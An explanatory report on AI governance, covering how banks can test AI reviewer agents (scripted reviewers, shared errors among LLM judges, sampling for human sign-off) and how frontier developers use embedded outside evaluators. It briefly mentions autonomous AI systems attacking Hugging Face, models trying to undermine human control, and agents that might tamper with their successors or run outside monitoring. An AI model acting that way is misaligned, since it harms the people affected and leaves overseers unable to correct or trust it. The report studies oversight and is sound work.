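Deloitte suggests a practical test of a Specification: whether human reviewers can reach a decision from it without going back to the owner. This is a good test of a record, but not every review should rely on the record alone. In the January review, the reviewer had to talk to two clerks to learn why clerks approved bank transfers in six seconds.

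### What AI adds to ordinary automation

Much of Deloitte's design is ordinary software, such as structured records and release checks. A bank that compared the whole system with its old manual reviews might credit the AI with improvements that came from this software. *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* (Ahmadi Achachlouei, 2026) proposes a way to avoid this mistake. The paper is about checking conventional credit models, but a bank could use the same method for reviews of agents.

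It defines three ways of working. P0 is the bank's current practice. P1 adds versioned digital evidence and compulsory automatic tests that use no language model and always give the same result for the same input. P2 adds one task for an AI agent, such as reading the developers' documents and drafting findings. Comparing P0 with P1 shows what ordinary automation contributes, and comparing P1 with P2 shows what the agent contributes. The agent gets credit for detecting a fault only if P1 has not already reported it.

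To test the scoring method, Ahmadi Achachlouei created six versions of an artificial credit scorecard, which approves applicants who score at least 550. Four versions contained a total of five planted faults, and two were sound. In one version, a wrong weight raised an applicant's score from 536 to 561 and changed a refusal to an approval. In another, the software put applicants exactly on a boundary into the wrong group. This raised their scores by 11.5 points but left the decision unchanged, so a test that compared only decisions would have missed it.

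P1 reported both of these faults and a gap in the test plan at that boundary. It missed the other two faults. The developers called their default forecasts acceptable, although one group of customers had 45 defaults when 20 were expected. A study of applicants' districts also lacked the figures needed to show whether some groups were affected more than others.

Ahmadi Achachlouei then scored five scripted reviewers, simple programs that stood in for good and bad AI agents.

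| Scripted reviewer | Behaviour | Faults found, out of 5 | Faults found beyond P1, out of 2 | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | Gives the prepared correct answers | 5 | 2 | None |
| Parrot | Repeats P1's report | 3 | 0 | None |
| Escalate-all | Also escalates every case and asks for more evidence | 3 | 0 | 12 unnecessary actions |
| Decoy flagger | Also reports harmless differences as defects | 3 | 0 | 9 false alarms from 14 harmless differences |
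| Anchored | Also accepts what the developers say | 3 | 0 | Endorses all 3 false statements |

The four flawed reviewers scored the same on simple measures. Each got four of the six cases right and found three of the five faults, all three of which P1 had already reported. Counting only what each reviewer added to P1's findings, along with its other errors, distinguished all five reviewers.

If ordinary software could have caught a fault that the agent found, the method adds a check for it to P1 before the next round. Ahmadi Achachlouei did this once, adding a check that compares expected and actual defaults in each group. P1 then reported four of the five faults. The parrot's score also rose from three to four, although the parrot had not changed and still added nothing. The ideal reviewer kept separate credit for discovering the fault.

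This test used no language model, so it can't show whether a real AI reviewer would add anything. Ahmadi Achachlouei wrote both the scripted reviewers and the scoring rules, so the neat separation is unsurprising. But the test does show how easily a bank could overrate an AI reviewer that merely rewrites the output of existing tests in good prose.

The paper also reports that earlier versions of the test system passed all their own checks, 62 out of 62 in one case, while containing nine defects between them. One version never ran the software it was supposed to test, so every comparison passed. Ahmadi Achachlouei found all nine defects in reviews done with AI tools. This is modest evidence for AI-assisted review, since nobody measured what a person would have found alone.

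An AI reviewer must also save enough staff time to pay for itself. If C is its fixed cost, N the number of reviews, c the extra cost per review and r the hourly cost of staff, the average saving per review must be more than:

(C/N + c) ÷ r

Ahmadi Achachlouei gives an example with a fixed cost of $100,000, a cost of $100 per review and staff time at $150 an hour. At those prices, a bank that reviewed 12 agents every quarter, or 48 reviews a year, would have to save about 14.6 hours per review to recover the cost in a year, after subtracting the time people spend checking and correcting the AI's work. That is more than a third of a 40-hour review.

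### Who makes the decision

Deloitte and Ahmadi Achachlouei disagree about how much authority to give an AI reviewer. Deloitte would let Risk Agents settle most cases. Ahmadi Achachlouei would let an agent propose findings and tests but never waive required work, set a severity, approve a model or close a finding. If the agent's proposal fails to save properly, the case stays open and is not approved.

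Ahmadi Achachlouei's rule is safer, but it leaves every decision to people, so a bank with 10,000 agents would still have a bottleneck. A sensible compromise would be to follow the rule for high-risk agents and let Risk Agents settle routine cases in the lower tiers, provided that a Risk Agent's own rating doesn't determine which agents people review.

The same problem affects other systems that call for human help. Shankar S, a private individual who responded to the FSB's consultation, argues that the FSB's list of oversight methods doesn't address whether the oversight is independent of the system it oversees. In the FSB's examples, people step in when an AI system reports low confidence or when software detects that a customer is frustrated, so a mistake would not trigger human review if the system reported high confidence and nobody was upset.

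Banks can reduce this problem by escalating cases based on facts that ordinary software can check, such as whether an agent can pay money or delete records. A human would then review the refund agent even if a Risk Agent rated it harmless.

### Can an AI reviewer be independent?

An AI reviewer can be connected to the agent it reviews through a shared employer, a shared base model or shared training data.

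Human risk officers share an employer with the people they review, so firms usually protect their independence with separate reporting lines and pay. An AI reviewer is not paid, but somebody writes its instructions, chooses its evidence and sets its thresholds. If the department under review can change any of these, it can influence the result. The second line should therefore control them and keep a record of every change.

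Changing reporting lines cannot fix the technical weakness that arises when an agent and its reviewer share a base model. If the refund agent misreads a smudged date because of a flaw in its base model, a reviewer running on the same model may well misread it too, which would be a common-cause failure. In the 2026 experiments by Srinivasan and colleagues, where every agent in a team ran on the same model, telling agents to review one another's work did not reliably help.

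A reviewing model from another developer may still make the same mistakes as the agent it reviews, because developers train their models on much of the same public text. A bank usually can't inspect the training data to see how much the two models have in common, so it can only test how often both get the same case wrong.

### Why overall accuracy is misleading

Suppose the refund agent decides 10,000 claims and gets 500 wrong. An AI reviewer then decides the same claims, is also right 95% of the time, and flags every case where it disagrees. The outcome depends on how often the two systems make the same mistakes. In the last column, the reviewer repeats half of the agent's 500 mistakes.

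| | Unrelated mistakes | Partly shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions caught | 475 | 250 |
| Wrong decisions missed | 25 | 250 |
| Correct decisions flagged by mistake | 475 | 250 |
| Cases where the two systems agree | 90.5% | 95% |

The reviewer is equally accurate in both columns, but in the second it misses ten times as many of the agent's errors. Managers might easily prefer the reviewer in the second column because it raises fewer false alarms and agrees with the agent more often.

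Researchers measure this overlap by comparing how often two systems agree with how often they would agree by chance, given their accuracy. For yes-or-no decisions, the measure is:

k = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Two unrelated systems that are each right 95% of the time would both be right in 90.25% of cases and both wrong in 0.25%, so chance agreement is 90.5%. k is therefore 0 in the first column and (0.95 − 0.905) ÷ 0.095, or about 0.47, in the second. A bank could calculate k for its own agent and reviewer from a few hundred past claims that experienced clerks have decided.

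### How often models share mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared language models on two large sets of multiple-choice answers, checking whether models that got the same question wrong had picked the same wrong answer.

| | Helm | HuggingFace |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Same wrong answer, when both were wrong | 60% | 42% |
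| Expected if models picked wrong answers at random | 33% | 13% |

Part of this overlap could come from questions with one especially tempting wrong answer, which might also fool two unrelated people. The comparison can't separate that effect from the effect of shared training data. But the cause matters less to a bank than the result, because the reviewer misses the error either way.

Models from the same company shared more mistakes. On HuggingFace, sharing a company or a basic design made more difference than accuracy did, but on Helm accuracy mattered more. With accuracy held constant, two models on Helm from the same company gave the same wrong answer about 2 percentage points more often. Two models that were both one standard deviation more accurate than average did so about 13.5 points more often. A bank that replaces one leading model with another from a different developer may therefore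 gain less independence than it expects.

Developers' names don't always show whether two models will make the same mistakes. On HELM, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting them.

Kim and colleagues also had models mark other models' answers. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. The effect was often larger for models from the judge's own company. Judges underrated models more accurate than themselves because they could not recognise correct answers to questions they would have got wrong. An old, cheap reviewer might therefore raise many false alarms about a newer agent.

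Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied the same bias with nine judges and 39 models on a set of hard questions. The judges decided whether written answers were correct without seeing the official answers. They gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of the difference in scores was deserved, because the more similar models also tended to be more accurate. After adjusting for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

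In one example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers and 67% of a Llama model's answers as correct. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the smaller Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. The large model overestimated both models' accuracy and ranked them in the wrong order.

This bias could affect Deloitte's design if a bank ran every agent on the same base model. A Guidance Agent would help write the Specification, a Control Design Agent would propose the controls, and a Risk Agent would then judge work produced partly by its own base model. Nobody seems to have measured the bias in this setting, but a bank could test for it by giving Risk Agents matched documents written by people and by different models.

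Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier and questions with known answers, so their percentages don't apply to the much stronger models of late 2026 or to reviews of risk assessments. But given this trend, banks have little reason to assume that better models have solved the problem.

### How to use an AI reviewer

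Fixed checks, such as a script that compares approvals with live settings, should come first because they take few resources to run and don't share a base model with anything. An AI reviewer is more useful for work that needs reading, such as looking for a common cause in 300 complaints or checking whether a risk assessment covers forged receipts.

The reviewer should also see different evidence. The FSB says comparing two systems is most helpful when they use different data or methods. An AI reviewer that works from the payments ledger and the customer's original documents might catch a mistake in the refund agent's log. If it reads only the agent's summary of each claim, it will inherit any error in that summary.

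The base model should be different too, but the bank should choose it by testing how well it catches the agent's errors. Suppose a weaker model is right only 90% of the time, but its mistakes are unrelated to the agent's. It would catch 450 of the 500 wrong decisions, while the more accurate reviewer, whose mistakes overlap with the agent's, would catch 250. The weaker model would also flag 950 correct decisions, which staff would have to sort through. That extra work might be acceptable for bank transfers but probably isn't for $20 card refunds.

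Reviewers can measure the AI's miss rate by planting errors in copies of the records, but they need to plant many. If they plant 12 and the AI catches them all, its true miss rate could still be as high as 22%, at 95% confidence. To show at the same confidence level that the AI misses no more than 1%, they would need it to catch 299 out of 299. Ahmadi Achachlouei adds that variations on one fault don't count as separate tests, since an AI that catches one version will probably catch the others.

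The test set should include harmless oddities as well as planted faults, or a reviewer that flags everything would get a perfect score. If the AI returns no answer or an unusable one, that should count as a miss. The bank should keep the cases private, because published ones may end up in a model's training data. Even a good test covers only the faults somebody thought to plant, so people also need to recheck a random sample of real cases that the AI passed.

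### Whether human sign-off still means anything

The value of human sign-off, the usual reassurance about AI reviewers, depends on how much time the person has for each case. Suppose Risk Agents assess 10,000 agents outside the top tier every quarter, and one human reviewer has 400 hours to sign every assessment. She has 2.4 minutes for each, barely enough to read the summary.

She could use the same hours differently. If the Risk Agents escalate 5% of the 10,000 cases, she can spend half an hour on each of those 500, which takes 250 hours. That leaves time to spend half an hour on each of 299 cases chosen at random from the 9,500 that the Risk Agents settled. If she finds no mistakes in this sample, she can be 95% confident that they got no more than about 1% of the 9,500 wrong.

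One per cent of 9,500 is 95 wrong assessments, and the bank has to decide whether it can tolerate that many. With 10,000 rushed signatures, it would have no estimate of the number of errors, and its records would wrongly suggest that a person had considered every case. It would be more honest for her to sign a statement about the system as a whole, giving the results of the sample, the planted errors and the rule for escalation.

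The FSB says people can oversee AI meaningfully only if they have the ability, authority and incentive to intervene. It suggests judging staff on the quality of their decisions and using the cases where they overrule the AI to improve it. It also suggests that firms investigate staff who approve everything, as well as patterns of overruling that may mean the AI is pursuing the wrong goals.

Sign-off works better when one decision covers many events. The Asian Banker describes a case from the FSB's report in which a large bank's agent proposes rules for detecting fraud, and human analysts approve every rule before it takes effect. The system behind the agent monitors more than 80 million signals a day, which no team could check one by one. The agent has helped create or update three-quarters of the bank's card-fraud rules, and fraud losses fell by more than 20% from a year earlier.

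That comparison doesn't show how much of the fall was due to the agent, or how many of its proposals the analysts rejected. But a person can take time over approving a rule. In a governance review, the equivalent would be for people to approve the criteria that Risk Agents apply and to test them on old cases first.

People may also lose the skill they need to judge the AI's conclusions. According to DIGIT, the FSB's final report lists the deskilling of staff among the risks of AI. A reviewer who spends two years reading an AI's conclusions may become less able to reach her own, and new staff may never learn to. One precaution is to have her decide some cases before she sees the AI's answer, as the disputes clerk did in January with the refund agent's 59 claims. This keeps her in practice and shows how often she and the AI disagree when she hasn't been influenced by its answer.

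## Independent review inside AI developers

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind build frontier models, the most capable general AI models, and run large numbers of agents on them. Unlike most banks, they can't treat the base model as another company's product, and their agents help build the next model. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into its production software, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

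Suppose a research team at such a company wants its coding agents to start training runs without approval. As the first line, the team would test the agents and answer for what they do. The second line would ask whether the monitoring covers training runs and whether an agent could tamper with its successor, and it might allow only small runs at first. Internal audit would later check how the second line made that decision. These questions resemble those about the refund agent, but here a mistake could end up in a product that millions of people use, and most of the people able to spot it work in research.

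### Schuett's three lines

*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) explains how AI companies could adopt the three lines of defense scheme. Schuett had found no concrete proposal for doing so. Judging by public information, neither the big technology companies nor the smaller research labs used the scheme at the time.

| Line | Teams | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| First | Research and product development | Project and product leads, up to an executive such as the chief scientific officer |
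| Second | Risk management, legal and compliance | Chief risk officer |
| Third | Internal audit, perhaps with an independent ethics board | Head of internal audit, who reports to the board |

Some teams could belong to more than one line. Lawyers are in the second line if they only advise, but in the first if they are responsible for the company's compliance. Technical safety, ethics and policy teams have useful skills, but Schuett says companies should arguably not give them second-line duties, because those teams rarely see risk management as their job.

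Schuett is concerned more with harm to individuals, groups and society than with a company's own losses. The three lines could reduce such harm by exposing risks that nobody manages, perhaps because two teams each assume the other is responsible. They could also reveal practices that seem adequate but don't work, and give the board information that doesn't come from the executives it oversees.

Schuett concedes that this reasoning is theoretical. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors, 75% of those familiar with the three lines model said their organisation followed it, but Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. Even good evidence from other industries might not apply to companies built around research. How a company sets up the three lines probably also matters more than whether it has them.

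External auditors could do some of this work, but Schuett sees them as an addition to internal audit, not a replacement. External auditors may lack context, companies may not show them sensitive research, and their audits usually cover a single point in time. Developers' 2026 experiments with outside reviewers partly address all three problems.

### What the developers have now

The three companies write their own safety frameworks and revise them often, so this table gives the date of each version.

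| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Responsible Scaling Policy, February 2026 | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025 |
| Internal review | Staff review of the risk report | Safety Advisory Group of senior staff | Company governance bodies |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, answering to the board | Company leadership, overseen by a board committee | Company governance bodies |
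| Reports due | Every three to six months | Before certain launches, with no fixed interval | When a model nears or reaches a risk threshold, with no fixed interval |
| Agents used only inside the company | Covered through the models they run on | Covered if they greatly advance what AI can do | Large-scale internal use covered for models with certain research abilities |

Anthropic's internal review has the clearest public record. In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) published a report on the risk that Anthropic's deployed models would act harmfully on their own, together with an internal review by Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger and an outside review by METR, a non-profit evaluator. METR says the internal review came from Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team. METR also read a draft internal review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, according to its *Updated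 Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

A stress-testing team acts as a second line when it challenges its colleagues' arguments, and its members understand the models better than most compliance officers could. But it is the kind of technical safety team that Schuett would hesitate to use as a second line. Its independence depends on the same things as a bank reviewer's, such as who sets its members' pay and whether they can take a disagreement to the board. There is a similar concern about OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, because the leaders it advises also appoint its members.

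All three frameworks focus on what a model can do. Reviewers ask whether it could evade human control or help someone build a weapon, and whether the safeguards are strong enough. The frameworks do not specifically require them to check every quarter whether a particular coding agent still has a permission it was given for an earlier test. A developer with thousands of agents would need a separate governance review for that.

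Ordinary controls can also fail in these companies. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, software that screens for dangerous content. The gap affected the company's assessment of chemical and biological risks. A reviewer who regularly sent harmless test cases through the classifier might have found the gap much sooner.

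### What the EU and California ask for

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to the three lines than the companies' own frameworks do. The European Commission published it in July 2025, and all three developers have signed it (DeepMind through its parent, Google). Signing is voluntary, but it gives a company a way to show that it meets the AI Act's duties for the most capable models. The safety and security chapter divides responsibility for large-scale risks into four parts:

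- **Oversight:** a board committee or another independent body supervises how the company manages the risks.
- **Ownership:** the executives in charge of research and products manage the risks their work creates.
- **Support and monitoring:** a different executive, such as a chief risk officer, helps the owners and watches how they manage those risks.
- **Assurance:** a head of internal audit or someone similar checks whether all this works and reports to the overseers, with outside help where appropriate.

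The last three correspond to the first, second and third lines. The executive responsible for support and monitoring must not also run research or product development. A company that follows this arrangement can presume it meets the code's duty to allocate responsibility, but it may choose a different arrangement that suits its structure.

Signatories must also update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions, such as when nothing relevant has changed. The code covers models that a company sells or plans to sell in the EU, so it may not cover an agent running on a model used only inside the company.

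California's frontier AI law, passed in September 2025, requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose and notify to the state. This requirement doesn't specify who should review the assessments.

### Outside reviewers move in

Outside evaluators used to test mainly the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (September 2026) points out that this misses agents that a developer uses internally months before release, which could cause some of the worst harm. It also notes that much depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every agent, which testing the model alone can't reveal.

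Apollo Research's main example was an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo argued that the problem arose too early in development for a test of the finished model to catch it.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, so that it could assess the risks from AI agents the companies used internally. METR described the exercise as a pilot.

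In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" and cited the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised similar access the same month. But both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to a Reuters investigation summarised in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026).

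On 15 October, Anthropic announced that METR's access had begun. Anthropic explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it wanted outsiders to examine the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions. It says evaluators need expertise and independence, which includes owning no Anthropic shares. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR staff received company equipment and desks.

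OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four assessors. Apollo Research is examining whether models try to undermine human control and whether OpenAI would notice. METR plans to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and to test OpenAI's monitoring. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, is checking how well OpenAI's own tests detect problems such as deception.

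Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, has a different role. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI as saying that Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to make safety improvements. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but by the test used earlier, an adviser who helps fix a training run shouldn't also certify it.

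| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size and length | Six staff, ongoing | Six staff, four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Employee-like use of internal tools | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A few models, including at least one unreleased, and selected internal tests |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Two public reports | Transluce controls the text, but can't publish results on internal-only models |
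| Redaction | Anthropic can remove sensitive details | OpenAI can ask to remove confidential details, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can ask to remove non-public information |
| Right to explain the limits | METR can disclose that redactions happened and whether they mattered | Apollo can explain how redactions affected its conclusions | Transluce can report which requests for access OpenAI declined |

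Anthropic's review terms had improved quickly. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under an older agreement. They saw only the internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review. Anthropic neither vetoed nor redacted it, but an evaluator who knows that a veto exists may write more cautiously.

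Some researchers were disappointed with OpenAI's version. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four assessors seemed really able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

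Even in an approved conversation, Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it another way. In the refund agent's January review, two clerks explained why their colleagues approved transfers in six seconds. Under Apollo's terms, the reviewer would have had to ask the bank to confirm what the clerks said, or find other proof, before publishing it.

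OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* acknowledges that Transluce's access is not "employee-like" and says both sides intend a fuller assessment in early 2027. A short pilot is a reasonable way to find out which restrictions are necessary, although it isn't what Altman promised in September.

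### What METR added to Anthropic's August report

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is a good test of what an independent reader can add. Among other things, it covers how much AI had accelerated the company's own research. Anthropic's policy sets an early-warning threshold at roughly double the pace of progress, so a small difference in wording could matter a lot.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version of an Anthropic document with the private version, which METR was able to read. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

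Brinsa also reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in use on 15 July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the early-warning threshold already.

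The public sentence gave the central estimate accurately but left out the uncertainty, and only someone with both versions could see the omission. Comparing them is much the same check as comparing the refund agent's approval with its live settings.

METR's evaluators also made their own estimate, working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They started two months before the company announced their employee-like access. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts their effort at about two and a half full-time staff, who held around fifteen interviews and studied data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. At 40 hours a week for eleven weeks, that is about 1,100 hours, or 27 times as long as a full review of the refund agent. METR took no payment from Anthropic but received free use of its models.

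In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times. Scores on a combined index of benchmarks were climbing 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), but other reasonable analyses of the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. These estimates describe October, so they don't prove that the August report was wrong about July.

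At the estimated pace, which is twice the earlier one, a six-month report covers about as much progress as a one-year report would have before. Anthropic would have to report every three months to keep the amount of progress between reports the same.

Outsiders can't check most of this work. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Readers therefore can't fully repeat the analysis, and METR acknowledged that they had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, argued in October that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes.

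Brinsa quotes Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, as saying that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other labs how to go faster. The concern about other labs is serious, because faster AI development could increase the risk that the review is meant to assess. Withholding the details also benefits Anthropic commercially, and readers can't tell how much each reason contributed to any one redaction.

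On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It cited its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not its observations of current models. The timing doesn't show that METR caused the change. Better evidence of METR's influence comes from the spring, when METR (2026) found that part of the February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion, and Anthropic prepared a revised version.

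### Why an embedded evaluator is not a second line

The embedded evaluators can do part of a second line's checking, but none of its other duties. If METR discovered that some coding agents at Anthropic were running outside the company's monitoring, it could report this and publish it subject to redactions. Under the published terms, it could not suspend the agents, set a 30-day deadline for the engineers or refuse the next request for more permissions.

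The evaluators also work on the questions set out in their agreements, and nobody has asked them to review every high-risk agent or keep an inventory. Their access depends on the company's consent. Anthropic could decline METR's individual requests during the autumn assessment, and OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who work in its offices. A bank can't withhold consent in this way because its supervisor's powers come from the law, so Amodei's comparison with banking fits the evaluators' presence inside the company but not their authority.

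Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its people have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR relies on donations and has a conflict-of-interest policy, which protect it from some pressures but not from the influence of these ties. In an older post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight.

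Gyges wrote in September, before METR published its findings on the August report. Those findings embarrassed Anthropic shortly before it sold shares to the public, which is some evidence that METR can be frank, but the objection about authority remains.

External evaluators aren't a third line either, because that role belongs to internal auditors, who work for the company and can return every year. The Institute of Internal Auditors' scheme, which Schuett follows, treats outside assurance providers as separate from all three lines.

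Outside evaluators can do some things that employees can't. They can publicly disagree with the company and say when it has withheld important evidence. They can compare developers, as METR did with four of them in the spring, whereas an employee normally knows only one from the inside. If a company ignores a finding, its risk officer can complain to the board or, in some cases, to the authorities, but an outside evaluator can publish the finding in a report that customers and investors will read.

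Employees also have advantages as reviewers. A second-line reviewer at OpenAI could follow internal discussions for years, learn which teams skip steps, and speak to a worried engineer without asking the company for permission. She could examine a model that OpenAI never releases and require the model's owner to fix a fault, while Transluce can't publish anything about such a model. She could also check months later whether the fix still worked.

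Transluce's agreement provides a way to connect the two kinds of reviewer. Transluce will give an unredacted report to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can also take disputes over access to that committee. The committee could ask OpenAI's leaders why they declined a request or did not address a problem. Someone inside the company would still have to assign each finding an owner and a deadline, because the pilot ends after six weeks.
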